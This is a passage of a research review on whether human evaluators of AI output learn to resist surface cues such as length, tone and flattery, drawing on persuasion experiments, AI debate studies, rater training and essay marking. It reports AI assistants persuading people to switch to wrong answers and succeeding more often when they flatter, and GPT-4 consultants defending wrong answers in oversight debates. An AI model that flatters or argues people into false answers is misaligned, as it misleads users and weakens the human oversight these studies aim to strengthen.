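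Everyone who followed the assistant on this last question switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Feedback therefore protected people from an assistant with a bad record, but apparently made them easier to mislead when its record was good. Trusting a source that has been right four times is reasonable and saves effort, but it is less reliable than checking the fifth answer.

These experiments measure trust in a source, which is different from reliance on a textual cue. This is clearest with the one-line hints, which had no tone, layout or reasoning to judge. People with feedback still followed the reliable source more than the unreliable one, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between hints and conversations in how much the source's record mattered. Participants may simply have learned whether this assistant's answers were a good or bad sign of the truth, and could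 still be just as impressed by a long, confident answer from a source they didn't know. Such learning is also little use to people who compare anonymous models, as voters on Chatbot Arena do, because they can't tell which model's record applies.

The wording did affect how often people were persuaded. In Experiment 3, conversations that made a fluent argument persuaded people 42% of the time, while hints that gave only an answer persuaded them 17% of the time.

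Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. GPT-5 was more persuasive, succeeding in 83% of conversations compared with 65% for the humans. In the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People trusted GPT-5 from the start. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any record, 83% switched to its answer. Because trust was already high, feedback could do little to raise it and mostly lowered it when the assistant was wrong.

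### Noticing errors without learning from them

People without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those who had been arguing with an unreliable assistant were no more suspicious of it by the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

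This casts doubt on the idea that evaluators can supply their own feedback by checking answers. Someone who catches the error in the answer about Brazil may still trust the same model's next answer as much as before.

The experiments also offer some evidence about flattery, which is closer to a surface cue than an assistant's track record is. The researchers had an LLM label the techniques used in 3,563 conversations. When an assistant that disagreed with the participant used flattery, its odds of success were 55% higher, after controlling for whether it was right and how sure the participant had been. Because an assistant might also flatter people who are already changing their minds, the researchers analysed its opening message separately. Flattery in that message was associated with odds of success about 2.5 times as high, and it was the only technique there that predicted success.

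This is still a correlation, since nobody assigned the flattery at random. The analysis also combines people who received feedback with people who didn't, so it can't show whether feedback makes flattery less effective.

Participants with a high "need for cognition", a tendency to engage in effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. The assistant's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase on this scale. This result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of traits tested, but a similar result for changes in confidence remained significant.

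For most participants, feeling knowledgeable about the subject seemed to help less than being willing to think through the argument. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers, but they were no better at resisting the assistant afterwards. Self-ratings are crude, and only 3% of them were "advanced", so real physicists might well have done better.

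### Months of judging debates

A working evaluator gets far more practice than five conversations or 17 pairs of texts. The longest records of repeated judgment come from research on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who can't look up the answer decides between them.

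Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had 19 people debate and judge questions about science fiction stories from February to August 2023. The judges could not read the story, only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. After each session, the judges learned the right answer and wrote down why they had been right or wrong. The group also met regularly to go over sessions that had gone badly. Few evaluators of AI output get such thorough feedback.

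Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies, where a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. These figures don't measure whether judges improved, because they compare forms of argument rather than early and late judgments. The consultancies and the AI sessions started later in the project, when some judges already had months of practice, but that practice evidently didn't make these formats easier than the human debates judges had begun with.

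The judges still made some mistakes because of style. Michael and colleagues classified the causes of every wrong judgment, often assigning several causes to the same one. Of the roughly two dozen debates that judges got wrong, they relied on superficial behaviour by the debaters in 13% (about three) and were persuaded by rhetoric and style in 8% (about two). Judges much more often missed a clear argument (38%) or stopped the debate after a single round (25%). Surface cues were therefore a smaller problem than inattention in this group, although the researchers could only record the style errors they recognised.

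Overconfidence lasted too, despite a scoring rule that penalised it heavily. Each judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they extended the debate. A judge who was 80% sure and wrong lost 2.3 points, while one who was 99% sure and wrong lost 6.6. Yet when judges were at least 95% sure in debates between people, they were right only 88% of the time. They had ample feedback and a reason to be careful, but they had probably felt that sure only a few times each, which is not much to learn from.

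Other debate researchers have tried to keep learning from affecting their results. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks while the researchers refined the procedure. They then judged 47 questions each over another four weeks. They got no feedback after their initial training, "to reduce learning effects". The judges of debates were underconfident. When they watched a finished debate and were at least 75% sure, they were right 94% of the time. This can't simply be attributed to their training, because the debaters were also different and the confidence scale stopped at 95%, which kept judges from claiming certainty.

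A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), went further and gave each person only one debate, partly so that one debate could not influence the next. It collected 507 human judgments, and accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. This design is useful for testing debate itself, but it cannot show what judges learn from one debate that might help them in later ones.

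### How long the gains last and whether they transfer

Researchers don't know whether people keep what they learn from this kind of feedback. The Czech readers and the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments finished in one session and were not tested again. Dugan and colleagues' players kept getting feedback for as long as they played. To measure how quickly the gains fade, researchers would need to stop the feedback and keep testing people for weeks.

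Some of what readers learn might also not carry over to other kinds of text. The Czech readers saw AI text from a single model and usually found it easier to read than the human text, which included transcribed speech and internet posts as well as published writing. A reader who had learned to distrust smooth prose might do worse on a set of carefully edited essays, where the human texts would also be smooth.

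The debate judges picked up some tricks that depended even more on the model. In their feedback sessions they noted that GPT-4, when arguing for a wrong answer, might give away the right one if asked to summarize the whole story. They also learned to be suspicious of arguments with few quotations, because GPT-4 was bad at misrepresenting evidence. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended a wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. A more capable model could make both tricks useless. The judges also learned not to believe a debater just for engaging with them, which should stay useful for longer.

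Distrust of one assistant may not carry over to the next. Most participants in Experiment 4 had presumably seen a chatbot make mistakes before, but they still trusted GPT-5 in the first conversation. Jones and colleagues did not introduce a second assistant after the first had failed, which would have been a direct test.

In one experiment, Carro and colleagues tested for a kind of transfer by having people read a debate about one claim and then judge a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so there is no statistical evidence of any change. Even a clear improvement would have shown that people had learned about the topic, not that they had become better judges.

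The least certain inference is from detection to judging quality, because the Czech readers got no feedback on whether a text was accurate. Some of Jones and colleagues' participants got feedback on accuracy, but the researchers didn't vary the length, layout or tone of the arguments while keeping the content the same. None of these experiments combines such edits with feedback on which answer was correct, although both methods already exist. Researchers could give one group that feedback and another group none, then test both a month later on unfamiliar pairs from a new model.

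## Training evaluators before they start

Giving feedback on every judgment requires someone who knows the right answers, and in most grading work nobody does. Training evaluators beforehand on a few examples that experts have scored is easier. Psychologists have studied such training since the 1940s, mostly with managers who appraise employees, and medical schools have tried it with doctors who examine students. Some kinds of training make raters more accurate, but the kind that most resembles a warning about surface cues usually doesn't, and can make them less accurate.

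### Four kinds of rater training

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) sorted training programmes into four types. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for people who grade AI answers.

| Type | What raters learn | Equivalent for AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error training | Which common rating errors to avoid | "Don't prefer an answer because it is long" |
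| Performance dimension training | What each rating scale covers | Separate definitions of accuracy and helpfulness |
| Behavioural observation training | How to notice and record what happened before judging it | Listing an answer's factual claims before scoring it |
| Frame-of-reference training | What counts as good or poor on each scale | Scoring sample answers and comparing the scores with experts' |

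Programmes often mix these types. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) points out that frame-of-reference training often borrows from performance dimension and behavioural observation training.

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training, which teaches all raters the same standard. They thought that many inaccurate ratings came from raters who judged by their own standards. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes the usual steps, which would be easy to adapt for AI answers.

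The trainer starts by defining each scale. For accuracy, the definition might limit an answer with a wrong conclusion to at most 2 out of 5, however detailed its explanation. The trainer then describes typical answers at each level, and the evaluators score some examples alone. Suppose one evaluator gives 4 to the long, wrong answer about Brazil's population and 3 to the short, correct one. The trainer reveals that the experts gave them 1 and 5, and explains why, pointing to the division that exposes the mistake. The group discusses any remaining disagreements and moves on to new examples.

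This training shows evaluators both the right score and which features of the answer justified it, much like the "task information" that helped people in experiments on learning from cues. However, the training can only be as good as the experts' scores. If the experts also favour long answers, evaluators will learn to do the same, and comparing their scores with the experts' will make them look more accurate.

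### How much frame-of-reference training helps

Meta-analyses of rater training measure its effect with d, the difference between the average accuracy of trained and untrained raters divided by the standard deviation. Woehr and Huffcutt found a d of 0.83 for frame-of-reference training. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included over four times as many studies and found a d of 0.50, which lowers that figure to about 69%. That is still a substantial benefit for training that often takes about an hour.

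The larger analysis also shows that frame-of-reference training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on a measure that correlates a rater's scores with the experts' on each scale. If three answers deserve 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, a rater who gives them 3, 4 and 5 is too generous every time, but the correlation is perfect because the order and spacing are right. In his own experiment, Stamoulis found improvements in three of four standard components of accuracy, but not in elevation, which measures whether a rater's overall average is right. The lack of improvement in elevation may not matter much for preference labels, since an annotator comparing two answers only has to get their order right.

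Behavioural observation training had an effect size of d = 0.77 on rating accuracy in Woehr and Huffcutt's analysis, but Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, note that few studies have tested it. They compared several kinds of training in a study of 85 psychology students who rated an office worker on video. The students who received all four kinds combined came closest to the experts' ratings of the worker's performance. Training in rater errors improved students' scores on a quiz about rating biases, but such scores are much easier to improve than rating accuracy.

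The same experiment shows why studies of rater training need an untrained group for comparison. Students also watched a short film and marked on a checklist which events had happened in it. They did better each time they took this test, whatever training they had received, presumably because the film and checklist were the same.

Frame-of-reference training may not require a classroom. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay markers to train either in a group or at their own pace with individual trainer meetings. Both groups then scored the same 50 essays with about equal accuracy. This is useful for AI annotation, where people often work remotely. But the experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much either version helped.

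### Why warnings about errors can backfire

Rater error training is the most obvious way to reduce reliance on surface cues, because it tells people what they are doing wrong. In workplace appraisal, trainers mostly warned against the halo effect, which makes a person's scores on different scales too similar, and leniency, which means scoring everyone too generously.

The warnings did change people's ratings. In a 1978 experiment that Raczynski describes, 80 students rated their college instructors, and those with more error training showed less halo and leniency. Bernardin, who ran that experiment, and Pence then tested whether such training also made ratings more accurate. They randomly assigned 72 students to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training or no training. The students with error training again showed less halo and leniency, but their ratings were less accurate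 than those of either other group. A year later, Bernardin and Buckley recommended replacing error training with frame-of-reference training.

Other experiments have found that error training neither improves nor reduces accuracy. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy, while accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* likewise concludes from several earlier studies that error training had virtually no effect on accuracy.

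Stamoulis explains that error training can teach people a new pattern of responding, such as giving lower scores and varying them more between scales, that may be no more accurate than the old one. Suppose an employee deserves 6 out of 7 for planning, 6 for punctuality and 5 for communication. An untrained rater who is impressed gives 6 for everything and is off by one point in total. A rater who has learned to be suspicious of identical scores gives 6, 4 and 5, and is off by two. The second set of ratings has less halo but is less accurate, because the employee deserved similar scores on all three scales.

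In general, whether raters make these errors is almost unrelated to how accurate they are. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of rating errors and measures of accuracy. An employer who checks only whether annotators have stopped favouring long answers could wrongly conclude that their ratings are accurate.

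Warning annotators about length is a form of error training and carries the same risk. In the legal work that Yang and colleagues collected, the longer piece was nearly always the better one. A lawyer who responded to such a warning by preferring shorter pieces would have chosen worse ones. Annotators need to know when length is misleading and what to check instead, so they need examples as well as a warning.

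### Medical examiners and lasting effects

Results from medicine are less encouraging than those from workplace appraisal. Vergis and colleagues reviewed 14 studies in which senior doctors learned to rate trainees, and ten found no effect. Many of the studies were small, so they could have missed a real benefit. In one, eight surgeons rated a video of someone tying a surgical knot, and some of them first watched a video on rater errors. The training didn't improve their agreement, which was already high without it, but the trained surgeons wrote more specific comments.

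*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiners who watch students in medicine and related professions perform clinical tasks. Nearly all the attempts to align examiners' scoring used frame-of-reference methods, and the results were inconsistent. The largest study was a randomised trial with 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. The training group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent performance and a borderline one, seeing the experts' scores and reasons, and discussing them. When they scored two new performances, they were no more accurate overall than the control group, but they were more accurate on the borderline one, and the examiners with unusual standards moved closer to the rest.

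If training works similarly for AI answers, it should help most with close comparisons. Annotators probably have the most reason to fall back on length or tone in those cases, because neither answer is obviously wrong.

Training can also make examiners stricter without making them more accurate. In another study in the review, 21 doctors, some of whom had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, scored videos of 242 medical students. The doctors who had attended gave lower scores than the others, but their scores were no closer to the experts'. A stricter evaluator of AI answers might likewise take a point off every answer and still favor long ones just as much.

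Medical institutions often require examiners to take refresher courses, but Thampy and colleagues found no study that tested whether these work. There is also little evidence on how long the effects of the original training last. According to the review, two studies found improvements that lasted a month, but only one of them tested this properly. In that study, 36 physiotherapists scored videos, and some then took part in two 90-minute online discussions. The trained group was more accurate than the control group immediately afterwards and a month later, although people who had been accurate from the start did not improve.

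In the other study, training lasted a month, and nine raters then rescored the two videos they had scored before training. They could have remembered the videos, and the study didn't test whether any effect lasted after training ended. The review reports an improvement in this study in one place and no significant improvement in another. An older experiment found no better agreement two months after training, even among examiners who had received two and a half hours of it.

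The longest-lasting benefit in either medical review came from a four-day workshop. Vergis and colleagues report that doctors who attended it agreed more with each other, and still did eight months later. They consider this the only high-quality study of the 14. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, but the result suggests that the effects of training can last if there is enough of it.

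Training may also have less effect on experienced evaluators. Thampy and colleagues cite earlier research on assessing doctors at work, in which experienced examiners were sometimes less influenced by training, especially when the official standard conflicted with their own. Interviews in another study similarly found that some examiners adjusted to the experts' scores while others dismissed them, particularly if they found the reasons unconvincing. Experienced annotators may likewise need more convincing reasons than newcomers do to accept a standard.

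### Training people to recognise GPT-3

Research on training judges of AI output has mostly concerned detecting AI text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked online workers whether people or models had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Workers without training were right 57.9% of the time when the AI text came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, no better than guessing. The researchers then gave new workers one of three kinds of training before each worker judged five texts.

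In the simplest training, workers received instructions to look for repetition and factual problems, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could be misleading. Another group practised on three example texts and saw the right answer and a short explanation after each guess. A third group did the same with three pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-3. The table shows average results across stories, news and recipes, with 390 workers in each row.

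| Training | Accuracy | GPT-3 texts caught | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| Paired comparisons | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Only training with examples produced a statistically significant improvement, and it was not significant for any single type of text. Part of the change came from workers being more willing to suspect AI. Because half of the texts were human-written, the averages imply that workers without training recognised about 64% of those. This fell to about 60% with examples and to about 55% with paired comparisons, where the drop cancelled out much of the benefit of catching more GPT-3 texts.

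The reasons people gave changed much more than their accuracy. Clark and colleagues classified 150 comments from untrained workers and 150 from workers who had seen the examples.

| Type of reason | No training | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form, such as grammar, style or tone | 47.1% | 32.5% |
| Content | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| What machines can or can't do | 28.3% | 17.5% |

The three examples seemed to make people look beyond surface cues, but they came with explanations of what gave each text away, so some workers may have copied that kind of reason without changing how they decided. Others probably paid more attention to content but didn't know what to look for. One untrained worker judged a GPT-3 story by its meaning and still got it wrong. The story was about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and the worker thought it was too personal for a machine to have written.

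Useful evidence is also hard to find in the content of a passage of about 100 words. Workers agreed with each other only slightly more than by chance, whatever training they had. They should have agreed more if the content had contained clear clues and they had learned to use them.

The examples made people more confident. The share of answers marked "definitely" rose by about 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by about 5. Practising on three texts and seeing the answers may have made workers overestimate how well they understood the task. The instructions had no such effect, perhaps because reading a list of tips doesn't make people feel like experts.

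GPT-3 is an old model, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The gap between people's reasons and their accuracy still matters, because an employer who reads annotators' comments after a training course could easily conclude that the course had worked, even if accuracy had not improved.

### A course for intelligence analysts

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested a longer course on people who may have to judge images at work. Thirty-two US government analysts judged 40 images, some real and some AI-generated. They then took a 30-minute online course on signs of AI, such as badly formed hands, plastic-looking skin and impossible shadows, and judged 40 new images.

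The researchers report that the course raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72%. They attribute this mainly to a 14.2-point improvement on real images, which analysts had often called fake. That would be unusual, because earlier courses tended to make people more suspicious of everything. In one experiment that Kamali and colleagues describe, training improved accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it by 5 on real ones.

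However, the 9-point figure is twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images, not the effect of the course. One group of analysts saw set A before the course and set B after it, and the other group saw the sets in the opposite order. The figure is an interaction coefficient, which in this design compares how much the two groups improved. Both groups took the course, so its effect cancels out of the comparison.

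Readers can still work out the effect of the course from the published coefficients by comparing analysts who saw a set before the course with analysts who saw the same set after it.

| | Set A, before | Set A, after | Set B, before | Set B, after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real images | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated images | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 8 points |

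By this calculation, the course raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, mostly because analysts caught more AI images. Other results in the paper support the smaller figure. For example, the paper reports a 39.8-point gain on portraits, but analysts got 69.3% of portraits right before the course, so a gain that large would have taken them to 109%. In a separate analysis without this problem, analysts became significantly better at telling the two kinds of image apart (p = 0.003). They also became slightly more inclined to call images AI-generated, though that change could be due to chance.

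The course probably worked, and it didn't make analysts worse at recognising real images. But every analyst took it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of having already judged 40 images.

The results also hint that different kinds of experience affect how much people learn. Analysts with no background in digital forensics improved by 9.2 points, while those with more than a year of it improved by 2.0, perhaps because they already knew some of the material. By contrast, analysts who frequently used AI tools improved more than those who rarely did, by 7.2 points compared with 2.9. With only about ten people in each group, either pattern could easily be a coincidence.

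The analysts' explanations changed too. References to physical impossibilities, such as inconsistent shadows, fell from 20% of comments to 7%, while references to objects that couldn't work rose from 29.6% to 39.1%. One analyst wrote after the course that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". The comments also became more specific, as the trained surgeons' did. But analysts wrote fewer than half as many comments after the course as before it, and only 11 people commented in both rounds, so some of the change may be due to differences in who commented.

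Showing people examples seems to matter in this field as well. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg in which written checklists of visual clues, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. Clark and colleagues' instructions also did little to help readers of GPT-3 text.

### Guidelines, rubrics and calibration rounds

People who grade the quality of AI answers usually work from written guidelines or a rubric, a table describing what each score means. Rubrics can make it clearer what evaluators should judge, but evaluators still have to find the mistakes themselves, as Setnik, Park and colleagues point out in *Teaching raters to see* (2026). For example, a rubric can specify that an accurate answer scores 5, but the evaluator has to notice that 213 million isn't two thirds of 430 million. Even clear instructions can fail, as they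 did when Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers let an answer's irrelevance affect their judgment of its accuracy.

Setnik and colleagues recommend teaching people to use a rubric in stages. Raters first practise on short, simple examples with immediate feedback, then on realistic recordings, and finally discuss difficult cases with an expert. They also learn to separate what they observed from what they inferred. For an AI answer, "it cites four court cases" is an observation, while "it is well researched" is an inference that may be false if the model invented the cases. A small pilot with raters of teaching conversations had promising results for reliability, but it did not involve grading AI answers.

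Some projects that evaluate AI answers start with a calibration round, in which annotators score the same few answers and compare results. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice LLMs give, two raters first scored ten responses on scales from 0 to 3. They discussed any scores that differed by two or more points and agreed on how to handle recurring ambiguities.

This procedure is good at revealing when raters have understood a scale differently, but it is less likely to reveal a bias they share. If both raters give a warm but useless answer a helpfulness score of 3, they have no disagreement to discuss. After the round, they could agree more often and still be as impressed by tone as they were before.

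Comparing annotators with experts gives a better chance of finding a shared bias. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded LLM responses for 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and coded responses again. The researchers compared both rounds with three experts' codes, which shows whether each annotator moved closer to the experts. But all seven attended the workshop, so any improvement could be partly due to practice. To test whether annotators relied on surface cues, the second round would also need responses that differed in length or tone but not in content.

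Calibration can also be used to select evaluators. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, required annotators to complete a calibration phase and kept only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels. This selection may produce a better team even if the annotators learn nothing from calibration.

The choice of examples affects what evaluators learn from any of these methods. If every poor answer in a training set is long and every good one is short, annotators may just replace one surface cue with its opposite. Kamali and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their course, where most of the images were AI-generated. The few real ones contained flaws such as compression marks, so that analysts wouldn't treat every flaw as a sign of AI. A course for annotators could likewise include good long answers and poor short ones.

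## What long experience does to essay markers

Hardly anyone has graded AI answers for more than a few years, so researchers can't yet say how a long career of it changes the way people grade. Essay marking is the closest substitute. Markers score free text against a written standard, much as annotators do, and some are newly trained while others have marked thousands of essays. Researchers have studied essay markers for decades and know more about their use of length than of any other cue.

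Much of the early work was about disagreement between markers. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) traces research on giving a whole essay a single score back to British studies of the 1930s. In an American study from 1961, 53 readers from several professions scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale without training. *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016) reports that 94% of those essays received at least seven different scores out of a possible nine. One remedy was to average several markers' scores. In 1940 an examiner in Devon, England, had four teachers quickly score each of about 2,500 essays and averaged the results. But averaging can't remove a preference that most markers share, and most seem to give longer essays higher marks.

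Markers reward length even when their scoring guidelines don't mention it. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, cite a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between an essay's length and its score. Word count explained 39% of the variance in essay scores on the American SAT. On TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, a formula using only word count and its square explained 53%. Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, found that an early automatic scoring system for TOEFL essays explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what length explained.

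### Grammar, argument and the halo effect

Kim (2026), in *Where Student Teachers Struggle*, summarises the usual case for experience. Experienced markers collect more information before they settle on a score and consider a wider range of features. Novices concentrate on grammar and mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation, at the expense of the argument. They are also more prone to halo effects, where bad grammar or even bad handwriting lowers their marks for other qualities. If this is right, experience makes markers rely less on surface cues such as spelling mistakes, which they can spot without following the argument.

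Halo effects in marking can persist despite explicit instructions to avoid them. Fleckenstein and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment in which student teachers gave lower marks to essays with errors in punctuation, grammar and spelling, although the researchers had told them to grade only the content. In a 2010 study, good essays with more of these errors got lower scores even on criteria that covered only content. Experienced teachers also give lower grades to essays with spelling and grammar errors, but that isn't a halo effect if the grade is supposed to cover them.

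One of the more direct comparisons contradicts the usual account. Barkaoui (2010), in *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?*, had 31 experienced and 29 novice raters score essays by learners of English and explain each score. Both groups gave the most weight to how well the essay communicated. But the experienced raters cared more than the novices about linguistic accuracy and less about argumentation. They were also stricter and more often used criteria that weren't on the rating scale.

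According to McCallum's *Modelling Score Variation in Student Writing with a Big Data System* (2019), Barkaoui's novices had just finished teacher training, while the experienced raters had taught for at least five years. (McCallum gives the two group sizes the other way round.) Perhaps the novices stuck to the scale because they had no standards of their own yet, and the experienced raters noticed mistakes first because they had spent years correcting them. It is reasonable to value accuracy in a language learner's essay, so the experienced raters weren't necessarily judging badly. But the result makes it hard to believe that experience generally shifts attention from a text's surface to its argument.

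Kim's own study can't settle the matter, because all 161 participants were student teachers. Those who wrote better essays were not significantly more accurate markers, so being able to do a task well may not be enough to make someone good at judging it.

### Experience and accuracy

Experienced markers do not seem to be much more accurate than newcomers who have had some training. Attali describes a 1998 study of eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters. Before training, the inexperienced raters were less consistent and varied more in strictness, but after training the two groups were about the same. A 2011 study followed 11 raters over months of real exam marking. Some of the novices were unusually strict, lenient or inconsistent at first, but this disappeared in later months.

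*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) examined this on a much larger scale, using data from an English test that about 1.7 million American schoolchildren took in 2017. Raters scored short written answers from 0 to 2, and the scoring system secretly included some answers that experts had already scored. The 1,329 raters gave these answers 644,670 scores, which differed from the experts' scores by an average of only 0.15 points. Raters who had worked on nine or more scoring projects were no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four, after controlling for other factors. Education made no difference either, and raters as a group did not become more or less accurate as the scoring went on.

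Raters' scores on the qualifying test did predict their accuracy. All the raters had passed that test, which required at least 70% agreement with expert scores on ten answers, so experience might matter more among unscreened raters. The answers were also much shorter than essays and were scored on a three-point scale, which leaves little room for error.

How markers work may matter more than how long they have been marking. The thesis *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment* found that experience after training had little effect on scoring patterns, although agreement with the reference scores kept rising. The more proficient raters took longer to decide and went back to the benchmark examples more often, habits that an employer could also ask of new annotators.

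### Is length more important to experienced markers?

Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two comparisons in which the link between essay length and score was slightly stronger among experienced markers. It should be weaker if experience taught markers to see past length. One comparison comes from another paper that Barkaoui published in 2010, apparently about the same 60 raters. Barkaoui modelled how an essay's overall score related to its length and to its ratings on five qualities, such as organisation, and whether these relationships differed between experienced and novice raters.

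The other study, by Attali, recruited 48 people from an online marketplace for small tasks, none with substantial marking experience. They spent an average of 32 minutes scoring 20 essays on a six-point scale, seeing the correct score after each one. Eighteen did well enough to continue, and 14 of them marked another 100 essays without feedback. Attali compared them with 16 professionals who had been marking essays on the same tasks for at least nine months and had each scored thousands.

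The professionals' scores followed essay length more closely than the newcomers' did. Based on Attali's test statistic, a randomly chosen professional's scores would correlate more strongly with length than a randomly chosen newcomer's about 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Attali reports a p-value below 0.01, but the same statistic gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

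The professionals also didn't necessarily give length more weight. They were more consistent than the newcomers, and inconsistency weakens every correlation. The newcomers' scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the "true" scores, compared with 0.88 for the professionals. Suppose a professional's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with length. If a newcomer weighed everything the same way, but with enough random variation to lower the correlation with the "true" scores from 0.88 to 0.77, the newcomer's correlation with length would be about 0.53, and the newcomer would appear to rely less on length. This would fit Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that experts are more consistent than novices but no better at weighting cues.

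Neither comparison followed the same people as they gained experience. Barkaoui's experienced raters had spent years teaching, which involves much more than marking, and Attali's newcomers were the minority who had passed a test. Barkaoui called for studies that follow raters over time. The study of 11 raters did so, but it measured their strictness and consistency, not what they rewarded.

### What length adds to an expert's score

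Fleckenstein and colleagues first analysed 2,389 English essays by students in their 11th year of school in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write about whether it is more important for teachers to relate well to students than to know their subject. Two highly experienced raters from ETS, the organisation that runs TOEFL, scored each essay from 0 to 5. The average essay had 311 words and scored 3.35.

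To find out whether length mattered beyond the student's ability, the researchers estimated each student's proficiency in English from grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's rating of their own writing ability. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and general cognitive ability explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. Based on the published coefficients, an essay 82 words longer (one standard deviation) than one by an equally proficient student would be expected to score about 0.3 points higher.

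Better students tended to write more, but the correlation between proficiency and length was only 0.36. This suggests that raters were rewarding something other than good English, though not necessarily length itself. None of the four measures tested writing directly, so a student who was poor at listening but had plenty of ideas and organised them well could write a long essay that deserved its high score. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that such unmeasured qualities could account for part of the 24%.

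### Student teachers who preferred short essays

In the second study, 84 student teachers who had never marked this kind of text scored some of the same essays with the same rubric. The researchers used only essays to which both experts had given the same score, to make those scores as reliable as possible. Each student teacher marked nine essays, one for every combination of three expert scores and three lengths. Short essays had up to 261 words and long ones at least 319. This design separates quality from length, provided the expert scores measure quality. The table shows the student teachers' average scores.

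| Experts' score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| Average | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The student teachers largely agreed with the experts about which essays were better. But they gave short essays an average of 3.11 and long ones 2.70, even though the experts had scored them equally. Nearly 70% of that gap came from the weakest essays. Among essays the experts had given a 3, length made no significant difference.

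The researchers had expected the opposite. Longer texts had received higher grades in the only two earlier experiments they knew of on length and teachers' overall grades. The unusual mix of essays may have contributed to the result. In the full collection, only 15 of the 195 essays with a score of 2 were long, and only 22 of the 350 with a score of 4 were short. The student teachers saw equal numbers of every combination of length and score, so they had less reason than usual to expect long essays to be good.

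### When the experts set the standard

The larger problem is that the experts themselves may have favoured long essays. Suppose an expert's score equals the essay's true quality plus a bonus, *a*, if the essay is long. A student teacher's score equals true quality plus a different bonus, *b*:

expert's score = quality + a (if long)

student teacher's score = quality + b (if long)

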